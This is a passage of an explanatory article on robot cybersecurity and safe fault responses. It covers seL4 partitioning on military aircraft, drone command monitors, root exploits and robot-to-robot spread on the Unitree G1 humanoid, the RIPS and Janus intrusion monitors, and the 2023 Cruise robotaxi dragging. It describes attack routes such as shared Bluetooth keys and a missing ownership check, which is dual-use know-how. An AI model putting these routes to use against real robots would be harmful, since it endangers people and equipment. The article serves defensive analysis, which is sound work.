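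The red team's finding of no exploitable vulnerabilities is strong evidence, because few real attackers start with the source code and administrator rights inside the aircraft. But it applies only to the parts that the researchers had rebuilt. The Little Bird's flight computer still ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a comparable proof. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the mission computer sits between the flight computer and the outside world.

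DARPA's statement that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera partition is also too strong. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the argument linking the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole aircraft was still informal. DARPA later invited anyone at DEF CON, a hacking conference, to attack the quadcopter, and nobody took control of it. This is weaker evidence than the red team's tests because a conference visitor has less time and probably less information.

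### What a captured camera can still do

A hacked camera can still send false data through its permitted channel. On the quadcopter, the data go only to the ground station, but a false image could lead the operator to send a harmful command. On the Little Bird, the camera supports navigation, and its partition sends data to the mission manager, the component that plans the flight. The integrity property extends only to the mission manager's message buffer, not to what the manager does with the message. Klein and colleagues therefore want the manager to validate everything it receives from the camera. It could use the kinds of checks described for the two landers.

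The attacker can also crash the camera software or all of Linux. Air Force Magazine reports that the quadcopter then keeps flying under its legitimate ground station's control, and that ground controllers can restart the virtual machine remotely to regain control of the camera. The rest of the mission computer keeps running throughout, so the drone doesn't have to land first.

A restart removes the attacker's code from memory but not the flaw that let it in, so an attacker still in range may return the same way. If the malicious code came from the camera's supplier, as in the simulated attack on the Little Bird, the restart loads it again. Someone also has to notice the problem before restarting, which is hard when the camera sends plausible false images. While Linux starts up, a robot that needs the camera to navigate must have another way to fly or a safe state it can reach without the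 camera.

### Jamming, timing and errors in trusted parts

Partitioning can't keep the radio link open. Anyone with a strong enough transmitter can jam the signal or flood the receiver with messages that fail authentication. Cofer and colleagues treat this as unavoidable and require the aircraft to carry out a planned "no-communication" behaviour when the link fails. An attacker can trigger that behaviour at will, so it has to be safe wherever the aircraft is.

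The proofs also don't cover timing channels. The confidentiality proof covers information that passes through the kernel's stored data, but two components that share a processor can also affect each other's speed. An attacker who controls the camera might therefore, in principle, learn something about the keys from how long the camera's own operations take.

The design also assumes that the encryption is strong and the trusted components are correct. The programme rewrote many of these components in Ivory, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. Klein and colleagues point out that using Ivory makes a component robust but doesn't show that it does the right thing. A gateway written in Ivory could run without crashing and still accept a command with an invalid signature.

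Partitions also give limited protection against hardware faults. All the components on the mission computer share a processor and a power supply, so a failure in either is a common-cause failure that stops both the gateway and the camera.

### Harmful commands from an authorised sender

The gateway checks who sent a command, not whether the command is sensible. Cofer and colleagues chose this deliberately, assuming that an authorised user may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft, because engineers should not decide in advance what a military operator may need to do. They write that no straightforward remedy exists if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity.

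The researchers limited which orders each ground station could give. Under the communication standard that the Little Bird uses, one station may have permission to control only the camera while another may set waypoints. They used a model checker to verify that the aircraft would not act on a message from a station that lacked the necessary permission. This reduces the number of people who could misuse the system, but the station that controls the flight path can still send the aircraft into a hill.

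Amorim, Taylor and colleagues make this their main objection to HACMS in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025). They define a stealthy attack as one that causes harm using commands the protocol allows. MAVLink, a protocol that many drones use, has more than 300 commands, and some can crash a drone if they arrive at the wrong moment. As the previous section noted, physics-based checks can miss such an attack.

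An earlier tool by the same group, DATUM, checks each command against written rules before the flight software receives it. On an ordinary Linux computer, an attacker with administrator rights can bypass DATUM by redirecting incoming messages straight to the flight software. HACMS prevents this bypass but accepts harmful commands. An attacker who controls both the ground station and a driver on the drone can therefore defeat either defence used alone.

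The 2025 design combines the two. It uses seL4 to put the network software in one virtual machine, and the monitor and flight software in another. The network software decodes each message and writes it to a block of shared memory. That block is its only route to the flight software, and the monitor checks every command that arrives there. The drone's flight software, either ArduPilot or PX4, needs no changes.

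### Three attacks and what the monitor cost

In the first case study, the attacker changes a setting within its official range. By default, PX4 limits how fast a drone can pitch forwards or backwards to 220 degrees per second, but it lets the ground station raise the limit to 1,800. Earlier research found that 221 degrees per second could crash a drone when two other settings were high. DATUM can check the settings together instead of one at a time.

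The paper's example suggests that the rule is hard to write. The example calculates the highest acceptable pitch rate by multiplying three other settings, each with an adjustable weight. One of those settings is zero by default, so the limit would be zero and the monitor would reject every change. With positive weights, the limit would also rise as the settings rise, even though high values of those settings made 221 degrees per second dangerous. A working rule would need a different form, probably one based on tests of the particular drone.

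The second attack opens the drone's parachute while it is climbing. ArduPilot's documentation lists four conditions for opening it: the motors are armed, the drone is not in an acrobatic flight mode, it is not gaining height, and it is above a minimum altitude. Earlier research found that the software did not enforce these conditions. The monitor can reject the command unless all four hold, but this requires a correct altitude, so false barometer readings could still make the check fail.

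The third attack exploits the way a drone receives its route. The ground station first sends the number of waypoints, *N*, and then the waypoints themselves, and some software behaves unpredictably if a different number arrives. In a real incident, a pilot sent some waypoints twice, which caused errors, so the pilot uploaded a second mission. The drone began the second mission, then stopped following it and behaved as if it were flying the first. DATUM's rule accepts exactly *N* waypoints, without repeats.

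The monitor detected all three attacks when the researchers sent it the messages. This shows that it can enforce the rules they wrote for those attacks, but the test did not measure how it would perform against an attack they had not studied. The researchers also measured delay and memory use while simulated drones flew a 25-waypoint route.

| Set-up | Delay, ArduPilot | Delay, PX4 | Memory, ArduPilot | Memory, PX4 |
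|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux alone | 3.4 ms | 1.0 ms | 39 MB | 90 MB |
| seL4 partitions | 3.8 ms | 6.7 ms | 71 MB | 121 MB |
| seL4 partitions and DATUM | 4.1 ms | 6.9 ms | 85 MB | 135 MB |

The monitor added only about 0.25 ms and 14 MB in each case. Most of the extra delay for PX4 came from the shared memory between the partitions, which each side checks continually for new messages. Amorim and colleagues expect a more careful version to be faster. A 7 ms delay matters little for a command from the ground, since a drone flying at 15 m/s covers about 10 cm in that time.

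All the tests ran in simulation, on a desktop-class machine with 16 processor cores and 64 GB of memory. The researchers expect similar results on a real drone because it runs much of the same code. But a small onboard computer has less processing power to spare for constantly checking shared memory, so the delay could well be longer.

The combined design still accepts harmful commands that break no rule. An attacker in the ground station could send a correctly formatted route of exactly *N* waypoints that ends in the wrong place. A geofence, a boundary that the drone must not cross, would limit the damage. But the ground station normally sends the geofence too, so the operator would have to set it before take-off and have the monitor reject later changes.

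Stricter rules can also block a command that would save the drone. Amorim and colleagues give the example of a skilled pilot who opens the parachute outside the permitted conditions to slow the drone before a head-on crash. They accept this drawback because unskilled pilots make dangerous mistakes, and they let engineers adjust the rules to suit their operators. Stricter rules seem the better choice for a delivery drone over a city. But Cofer and colleagues had in mind a military aircraft, whose operator might have a good reason to break almost any rule.

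### Adding partitions to an existing aircraft

Few manufacturers can afford to redesign a robot's software from scratch, so Klein and colleagues describe four steps for converting existing software. First, engineers move all of it, unchanged, into one virtual machine on seL4. This adds no security by itself, because an attacker inside the virtual machine can still reach everything there. Second, they split the software into several virtual machines with narrow connections between them. Third, they rewrite the most critical parts as small components that run directly on seL4. Finally, they assess the security of the whole system.

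In the second step, using more partitions limits an attacker to a smaller part of the system, but each partition adds engineering work and communication delay. In the simplified version of the Little Bird that Klein and colleagues describe, the camera and Wi-Fi remained in a Linux virtual machine because rewriting them would have taken a lot of work for little benefit.

The conversion was still a large job. DARPA reports that the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. The Little Bird conversion took three phases, starting with seL4 under the unchanged mission software and ending with new control code on the flight computer. Boeing's engineers did most of the work with some support from the researchers, so a manufacturer can apply the method without a staff of proof specialists. In flight tests, the helicopter kept its original functions, and the pilots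 noticed no difference in how it flew.

A more recent project has so far completed only the first step. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes how Collins Aerospace ran its RapidEdge software, which lets several drones plan and fly a mission together, unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4. In a simulation that included the real computer board, several drones completed a surveillance mission and behaved as they had in an earlier flight demonstration.

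RapidEdge needs several processor cores to run fast enough, but seL4's support for multiple cores was still under development. Collins therefore ran part of the software on seL4 and simulated two other RapidEdge applications elsewhere. The partition controls everything that enters or leaves the software inside it, but an attacker who took over one part of that software could presumably reach the rest. The company plans to add firewalls and a behaviour monitor, which would bring the design closer to the one Amorim and colleagues propose. Many robots on sale have no partitions, including the Unitree G1 in the next section.

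### The cost of proof

The original proof of seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to verify 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The Little Bird's original mission software was ten times as long as that C code. At the same rate, proving all of it correct would have taken 200 person-years, and Boeing would have had to revise the proof whenever it changed the code. Partitioning avoided most of this work because the researchers could rely on the proof of a small kernel and leave Linux and the camera unverified.

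Even the trusted components were too expensive to prove fully correct at the time, so the HACMS team used a safer programming language instead. AI may have changed this. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models unusually well, because a small, reliable checking program rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again, so the model's mistakes only waste time.

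In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic worked with the verification firm Theorem, and its model Claude wrote the proofs. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) gives their length as 180 million lines, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. If all 15 people named on Anthropic's report had worked full time for six weeks, that would come to less than two person-years, not counting the cost of computing.

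The proofs establish less than those for seL4. They show that 239 test programs built from the libraries will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 MB. They assume a single-threaded program on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A proof like this for a camera's image decoder could rule out the kind of flaw that let the attackers into the quadcopter, but it would not show that the decoder produces the right image. Most robot software also runs many threads at once, which makes it harder to verify.

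Google DeepMind has since produced a proof closer to what a robot's gateway needs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents, working with human engineers, proved that the Signal messaging app's compiled encryption library matches its specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof and flagged 1 per cent of the code for people to review. The quadcopter's crypto component has a similar task, and the whole design depends on it, so it would be sensible to verify it first.

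Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone must specify how the software should behave before proving that it does, and that attackers may exploit behaviour the designers did not foresee. A proof that a monitor enforces its parachute rule would be of little use if the rule left out one of the four conditions.

A proof can also depend on unverified software underneath it. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a verified version of the zlib compression library with many unusual inputs and found a buffer overflow. The verified program relied on the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof, and the error was in that runtime.

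## The Unitree G1 humanoid: one compromised computer with control of the robot

The Little Bird's rebuilt mission computer stopped a hacked camera from reaching the flight controls. The G1, a humanoid that the Chinese company Unitree sells to laboratories, universities and other buyers, has no comparable barrier between its radios and its motors. Researchers showed in 2025 that anyone within Bluetooth range could take full control of it, and another researcher did the same by a different route in 2026.

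### The 2025 audit

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the G1's software, network traffic and Bluetooth link. An owner connects a new robot to Wi-Fi by sending it the network's name and password over Bluetooth. Every unit encrypted this exchange with the same keys, so anyone who extracted them from one robot could communicate with all the others. The program that received the Wi-Fi details did not check them for hidden commands, and it ran as "root", the Linux account with unlimited rights. Several of Unitree's other humanoids and robot dogs had the same flaw.

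Programs inside the robot exchanged unencrypted messages, so anyone on the local network could intercept the microphone, camera and lidar data. The robot also sent a status report to outside servers every five minutes without notifying the operator. The captured reports covered the battery, the joints and the running software. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a longer account of the work, states that the robot sent out audio and video too, but the joint paper says the team could not confirm this from its limited inspection.

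The same researchers rated the G1's security as the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. It encrypts its configuration files and generates new passwords each time it starts. Their comparison table also lists it as having no hard-coded secrets, which is hard to reconcile with the shared keys. But encrypting the maker's configuration files does little to stop a hijacked Bluetooth program from reaching the motors.

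IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025, that the company stopped replying in July, and that they published the flaw in September. Nine days later Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

### Two more routes in August 2026

On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two further ways to gain root access, this time on the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists as a separate model. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that both give access to the "locomotion PC", the computer that makes the robot walk.

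The first route starts on the robot's local network. VulnCheck's security advisory *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* reports that anyone on that network could send control messages to the robot's internal services without authenticating, and that the chat service could write files outside its own folder.

The second route started over Bluetooth and required a key specific to the robot. This should have been safer than one key for the whole fleet, but Unitree's cloud service gave the key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. The key unlocked the Wi-Fi set-up program, which contained a memory error and again ran as root.

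*Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a Russian report from Хакер, gives the tested range as firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 and says Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. VulnCheck's advisory and *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, list all firmware through 1.5.2 as affected, a broader range than was tested. The Hacker News cautions that the research timeline alone does not establish that version 1.5.1.1 is vulnerable.

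Unitree handled this disclosure better than the previous one. It added the ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026 and paid Laflamme $5,000. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal. Unitree had also prepared patches for most of the other problems, but when these reports appeared it had not confirmed which public firmware, if any, contained them, so owners had no version number to look for.

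### One robot attacking another

Laflamme also had one compromised G1 attack another over Bluetooth. He tried this with only two robots in one room, so the test shows that the attack can spread but gives little evidence of how far or how fast. The new ownership check blocks the exact sequence he used, but an attacker can still use the Bluetooth route with an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. If a company registers its whole fleet to one account, a single stolen login would presumably expose every robot.

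*Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital, describes a stage demonstration in Shanghai in late 2025. A hijacked G1 hit a mannequin on the head after a spoken command, and the attack then spread to other robots nearby. In a demonstration like this, the presenters choose the robots and place them close together. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* makes this point about the 2025 flaw, noting that spread in the field depends on distance, network layout, the mix of firmware versions and how quickly the manufacturer issues patches. A warehouse full of identical humanoids on one firmware version would be close to the worst case for most of these factors.

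### Which boundary would have helped

The G1 has two computers, but the division between them gives little protection against these attacks. Buyers may program only the second one, the "development computing unit", according to Unitree's developer page *About G1*. This separates the customer's software from Unitree's, but Unitree's computer still combines the jobs that the Little Bird divided between two machines. Mayoral-Vilches took the robot apart and found the main processor, the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module and the motor interfaces on one board in the chest. A single master program supervises 26 services, including those for walking, Bluetooth, chat, video and software updates.

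The table lists the boundaries an attacker had to cross, starting outside the robot.

| Boundary | Weakness on the G1 | What a working barrier would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | No check of who owned the robot (fixed in July 2026) | Strangers obtaining a robot's key |
| Bluetooth | First request accepted without pairing | A nearby device, or another robot, starting the attack |
| Internal messages | No authentication of the sender | A neighbour on the network controlling internal services |
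| Program rights | Wi-Fi set-up ran as root | One programming error giving control of the whole computer |
| Computer | Radios and motors share one machine | A hijacked radio program moving the robot |

Stopping the attack from spreading and preventing injury require different barriers. Separate computers for the radios and the motors could have kept the attacker from controlling the legs and arms, but would not have stopped one G1 from attacking the next, because a hijacked radio computer can still transmit. The ownership check makes the attack harder to pass on but gives no protection once an attacker is inside.

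Safety software on the same computer cannot replace these barriers. Laflamme warns that an attacker with root access could disable collision detection and other safety checks on a machine that weighs about 41 kg. Such an attack would be a common-cause failure because it would disable the walking controller and its safeguards together. Industrial robots often have a separate safety system. Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Hidden Risks of Industrial Automation Programming* concludes that when this system is correctly configured, an attacker would struggle to cause damaging movements but could still cause small movements and interrupt production.

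### Authentication in ROS 2

The G1 runs a 2020 version of ROS 2 that has had no support since May 2023. ROS 2 has offered protection for internal messages for years, and *SROS2* (2022) presents tools for setting it up. Soriano-Salvador, Martín-Rico and Guardiola Múzquiz (2024), in *Implementing a Robot Intrusion Prevention System (RIPS) for ROS 2*, describe four parts:

- each node proves its identity with a private key and a certificate signed by a trusted authority
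- encryption hides the messages from outsiders
- a code attached to each message reveals tampering
- a signed permissions file lists the topics on which the node may publish and those it may read.

With these in force, a chat node could publish text for the speaker but not speed commands for the legs. But the protection is off by default. Even after a developer switches it on, a node with missing or incorrect security files can still run unless the developer also selects strict mode.

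Like the Little Bird's gateway, this protection checks who sent a command but not whether the command is sensible. An attacker who captures an authorised node also gets its private key, and can then publish correctly signed and encrypted messages of any kind the node's permissions allow.

An attacker with root access to a computer that runs several nodes can do even more damage, because they can normally get the keys of all those nodes. On the G1, message authentication would have obstructed the attack through the local network. It would have helped little against the Bluetooth attack, which gives the attacker root access to the computer that runs nearly everything. Containing that attack would require partitions like those on the Little Bird, or separate hardware.

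### RIPS: looking for captured nodes

RIPS addresses this gap by monitoring for authorised nodes that misbehave. It assumes that authentication is on in strict mode. One program joins the robot's network as an ordinary node, reads messages, and checks at regular intervals which nodes exist and which topics they use. A second program applies the rules.

RIPS also requires multicast, in which a node sends each message once to all subscribers. Otherwise a compromised node could send a false command to the wheels without sending it to the monitor.

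An administrator writes the rules in a small programming language. Each rule has a condition, a question mark and a list of actions. In simplified form, the rule that protects the robot's front camera is:

`! topicsubscribercount(camera, 0, 4) ? trigger(COMPROMISED)`

The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule raises the alert level to COMPROMISED if more than four nodes are reading the camera topic. Other rules examine message contents, or respond to a conventional network intrusion detector or a signal from the administrator. The language checks every rule before it runs and rejects invalid ones, such as a rule about the list of nodes that tests message contents.

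Normally, only a person can lower an alert level. The administrator can mark a level as "soft", which lets a rule lower it by one step. Each level corresponds to an operating mode of the robot, so the response can be narrower than a full stop. One mode switches off the camera, another keeps the robot out of part of a room, and a third halts the robot.

The researchers tested RIPS on a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with one arm, while it acted as a receptionist at a party. The robot's software had more than 56 nodes and 213 topics. RIPS ran on a separate laptop, and the researchers ran each test ten times. The table gives median delays and, where the robot might be moving, how far it could travel before the response at its top speed of 1.5 m/s.

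| Attack | Monitoring | Delay | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder reads the front camera | List of nodes, every 0.5 s | 0.83 s | – |
| Intruder reads the front camera | List of nodes, every 0.1 s | 0.17 s | – |
| Video recorder node orders the robot to drive | List of nodes, every 0.1 s | 0.82 s | 1.2 m |
| Message contains known attack code | One topic | 0.16 s | 0.2 m |
| Message contains known attack code | Nearly all topics | 1.09 s | 1.6 m |

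RIPS detected all three attacks. These delays are short enough to protect privacy, since the intruder saw less than a second of video, but they are less adequate for preventing a collision. The warehouse robot in the first section travelled at the same speed and had 0.29 seconds before its brake had to engage.

The last two rows also show that broader coverage slows the response, which took about seven times as long when RIPS read nearly every topic. The researchers excluded one topic, a stream of three-dimensional camera data, because it slowed the whole robot too much, so RIPS does not inspect that channel. They traced much of the monitor's processing time to converting messages into text to pass them between its two programs, and plan to merge the two programs.

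The rule in the driving test names only the video recorder, so a different compromised node could have given the same order without raising an alarm. A tight permissions file should also have refused the recorder's request, so a rule like this is mainly useful where the permissions are too generous. Detecting a false but ordinary-looking speed command would take a rule about the robot's motion, because such a command lacks the known sequence of bytes that the third attack contained.

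RIPS also assumes that the attacker has not compromised RIPS itself. This was reasonable on the TIAGo, where RIPS ran on a separate laptop. If RIPS ran on the G1's main computer, an attacker with root access could switch it off.

### Janus: a monitor that the controller cannot switch off

*Janus*, by Longari, Jannone and colleagues, addresses this problem for industrial robot arms. A typical arm has a high-level controller that plans the movement and a low-level controller that adjusts the motors many times a second. Janus protects against an attacker who has rewritten the low-level controller's software. A monitor inside that software would be useless, because the attacker could rewrite it too.

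Running the monitor on a separate computer would avoid this but require extra hardware. Janus instead uses TrustZone, a feature of many ARM chips that divides one processor into a "normal world" and a "secure world". The motor software, which might be compromised, runs in the normal world and cannot access the memory or devices of the secure world, where the monitor runs.

A timer in the secure world interrupts the motor software at fixed intervals, and the motor software cannot disable it. The monitor reads the position and current sensors directly, before the motor software can alter the values, and compares the arm's motion with a physical model. If *τ* is the unexplained torque (turning force) at a joint, the residual *r* follows

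d*r*/d*t* = *K*(*τ* − *r*).

For a sudden, constant *τ*, this gives *r* = *τ*(1 − e^(−*Kt*)), so the residual rises towards the unexplained torque. With illustrative values of *K* = 10 per second, a torque of 30 newton metres and an alarm limit of 10 newton metres, the alarm triggers after about 0.04 seconds. A torque of 8 newton metres would never trigger it.

In simulations of a two-jointed arm, the monitor detected noise or a fixed error in the position readings within 0.08 seconds. When the attacker held the motor torque constant, detection took up to 0.39 seconds and the arm strayed by as much as 5 cm. On a real circuit board, each check took 1.4 milliseconds, almost all of it spent on the calculation rather than on switching between worlds.

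Slow attacks were harder to detect, as with the drones given false sensor data. When the position error grew steadily, the arm drifted up to 28 cm from a straight path without triggering an alarm. Longari and colleagues argue that slow attacks pose a limited threat of physical damage and are more likely to spoil products. That is plausible for an arm in a cage, but less so for one that works right beside a person.

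Janus would also need changes before it could protect a G1. It assumes that the high-level controller requests the right movement and checks only whether the motors carry it out. An attacker who controls the locomotion PC can change the request itself, and a harmful movement would then pass the check as long as the motors carried it out correctly. A protected monitor on a humanoid would need limits that do not depend on the request, such as a maximum joint speed or a minimum distance from people.

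### Alarms that let an attacker stop the robot

When Janus detects an attack, it stops the motors, and the arm stays still until someone restarts it. In RIPS, the administrator decides in advance which alarms may halt the robot. Both designs let software stop the robot without waiting for a person's approval, which makes sense when the robot could travel more than a metre while someone reads a message.

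The drawback is that an attacker can set off the alarm on purpose. In the RIPS test with attack code, any node that could publish a text message RIPS inspected could halt the robot by including the forbidden bytes. One of the paper's sample rule files can be abused in a similar way. It raises a low-level alert when too many nodes are running and cancels it when the number falls, but after more than five cycles it moves to a level that only a person can cancel. An attacker who can start and stop an extra node could trigger that level in seconds.

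How much this matters depends on what the attacker already controls. On the G1, an attacker with root access doesn't need an alarm to stop the robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that a simple attack might be just to reboot it. On a well-partitioned robot, a compromised camera cannot reach the motors, but a badly chosen alarm rule would let it stop the robot, which the partitions were meant to prevent.

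A sensible rule would first cut off the suspicious component and stop the robot only if its motion is dangerous or it cannot continue without that component. Similarly, if one G1 reports an infection, its neighbours could turn off Bluetooth and carry on. If every report stopped them all, one compromised robot could shut down the fleet. A humanoid may also fall if it loses power, so even a justified stop needs care.

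Someone standing next to a robot should be able to press a stop button without a password, but a remote stop command needs authentication. The G1's cloud service shows how a remote system can give the wrong people access.

### Whether anyone is watching

All of this assumes that someone notices an alarm, and the evidence on that is indirect. Soriano-Salvador and colleagues write that ROS 2 developers often neglect security, and cite a 2017 and 2018 internet scan that found more than 300 exposed robots running ROS 1. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he and Finisterre had tried to warn a British police force testing a vulnerable Unitree robot dog, but that the force ignored them. These examples suggest that many operators do not look for intruders, but none measures how many do.

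The problem extends beyond humanoids. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s round-up *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (4 December 2026) includes robot vacuum cleaners that could command one another and a robot dog with an open administration panel. It describes the practical risk to most households as small.

G1 owners can do only part of the monitoring themselves, because Unitree reserves the main computer for its own use. A monitor on the second computer could presumably read the unencrypted internal messages, but it would have no independent way to cut power to the motors. In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to put the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth, and said they would have to hack a robot before they could secure it properly.

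## Robotaxis at Cruise and Apollo Go: choosing a safe response to a fault

Many robots in the earlier sections had an obvious response to a fault, such as hovering, landing or cutting power to the wheels. A driverless taxi has no single response that is always safe, because people may be inside, beside, behind or underneath it. In October 2023 a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, pulled over after a collision in San Francisco when it should have stayed still. In March 2026 at least 100 Apollo Go taxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, remained stopped on busy roads in Wuhan, although moving out of the way might have been safer.

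### The minimal risk condition

Engineers design an automated car to reach a minimal risk condition when it meets a situation beyond its abilities, according to AVSC (2023), an industry consortium. The term comes from SAE J3016, a widely used classification of driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that J3016 defines it only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so despite the name, the remaining risk doesn't have to be the lowest the car could achieve.

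A car can respond to a fault in several ways, and each depends on different parts of the car.

| Response | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard at once | Brakes | A following vehicle hits the car |
| Slow to a stop in the lane | Brakes, steering and a view of the lane | The car blocks traffic and strands its passengers |
| Pull over | Steering, sensors on all sides, the map | The car hits or drags someone it has not detected |
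| Continue with reduced function | Nearly everything except the failed part | The fault is worse than the diagnosis suggests |

The first three responses end in a minimal risk condition, while the fourth postpones it until the car reaches a better place to stop. Responses lower in the table generally leave the car in a better position, but they rely more on sensors and software that may be faulty.

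### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

An empty Cruise taxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the junction, against her signal. As both cars accelerated towards the crossing, she walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the next few seconds from reports by the engineering consultancy Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel, both hired by Cruise. The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. The taxi's software had tracked her for more than half a minute, but it dropped the track 2.0 seconds before the impact and then detected her only intermittently. With 0.78 seconds left, she entered the taxi's lane about 21.5 feet (6.6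 m) ahead. The taxi was moving at 18.4 mph and still accelerating. It sent a command to brake about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent found that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided the impact. The stopping formula from the first section supports this. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act (an illustrative figure), a car moving at 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s) travels 1.6 m before it starts to slow. It can stop in the remaining 4.9 m by braking at about 6.9 m/s², which most cars can manage on a dry road. The half-second delay alone used up about 4.4 m.

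The taxi's front wheel ran over the pedestrian, and the taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, with the pedestrian still underneath, and reached 7.7 mph. At 3.8 seconds the left front wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the taxi's motion. Two seconds later the software responded to the wheel slip by slowing the taxi, which came to rest at 8.8 seconds. It had dragged her about 20 feet and might have continued for up to 100 feet if the software had not responded to the wheel slip.

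### Why the taxi pulled over

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, describes the component responsible, the "Collision Detection Subsystem". It chose between pulling over and remaining stationary based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The subsystem classified this frontal impact as a side impact and chose to pull over. Koopman adds that the taxi's own body contributed to the mistake by blocking much of its lidar's view of the pedestrian at close range.

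Because of an error in the map data, the software also failed to recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it. According to Cruise's summary of the Exponent findings, this was a contributing factor, and the main reason for the pullover was the misclassified impact.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The subsystem ran as designed but produced a harmful command, so the cause was a design error. A heartbeat or self-test would have reported the car as healthy.

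Better use of any of several pieces of information could have changed the response. The sensors had already collected most of them.

| Information | What the software did | Response it supported |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 s before impact, the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision | Did not consider a collision between them | Slow down |
| 2.9 s before impact, a camera recorded the Nissan hitting her | Held its speed, then lost track of her | Brake, and assume she was still close |
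| The front bumper touched her first | Registered a side impact | Stay still |
| The taxi was already in the outermost lane | Relied on a map that did not show this | Stay still |
| The left camera showed her feet and lower legs | Detected them briefly but did not classify them | Stay still |
| The left front wheel was spinning | Began to slow the car after 2 s | Stop at once |

The Cruise taxi needed a rule against moving when it had just hit something and had lost track of a person a few feet away. It could have followed that rule without tracking the pedestrian continuously through the collision. Cruise employees described such tracking as unrealistic, using the phrase "insane hypothetical" in their discussions, and that may be a fair defence of the tracking software. But the missing track was itself evidence of a problem, as were the missing range readings on ispace's second lander.

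### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023. It updated the Collision Detection Subsystem and stated that a taxi with the update would have remained stationary after the October impact. The update therefore addresses the dragging, but the filing describes no change to the late braking or to the software's failure to anticipate the first collision.

The filing may also describe the hazard too narrowly, as collisions with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. The remote staff who watched the video reported that the pedestrian was on the taxi's bonnet first, and Koopman concludes that she was at least partly on it before the taxi ran her over. A remedy that worked only for people already lying on the road would not cover that case.

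Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with the old software once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is extremely rare for a single car, but a fleet of 950 cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years.

### Waiting for a remote assistant

Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for a remote assistant before moving. A remote assistant is a person in an operations centre who can see the car's video and give it guidance but, under AVSC's definition, doesn't control it directly. Cruise's assistants connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what was happening, but the taxi was already pulling over. If it had waited ten seconds, a person would have been watching before it moved, and the lane would have been blocked for only ten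 seconds longer.

Cruise had a reason to get its cars out of the way quickly. In August 2023, a long line of its taxis clogged streets in the North Beach district, and Koopman suggests that criticism of such incidents may have influenced the design. Pulling over was a reasonable way to avoid blocking streets, but the software did it even when the car's surroundings were most uncertain.

A remote connection also helps only if the person at the other end responds correctly. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them after about two minutes. Cruise first classified the event as a minor collision, and its crisis team took more than six hours to confirm the dragging. In October, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not told regulators about the dragging at their first meeting.

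The consortium's newer guidance, AVSC (2026), covers the training of remote assistants, including refresher courses, performance measurement and screen design. It is voluntary, but it reflects how much operators now depend on remote assistants.

Cruise's competitors have had related accidents. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that during a robotaxi trial in Zhuzhou by the company Hello, a car failed to stop immediately after a collision in November 2025, and a car pulled a pedestrian underneath it in December. The service was then halted.

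### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

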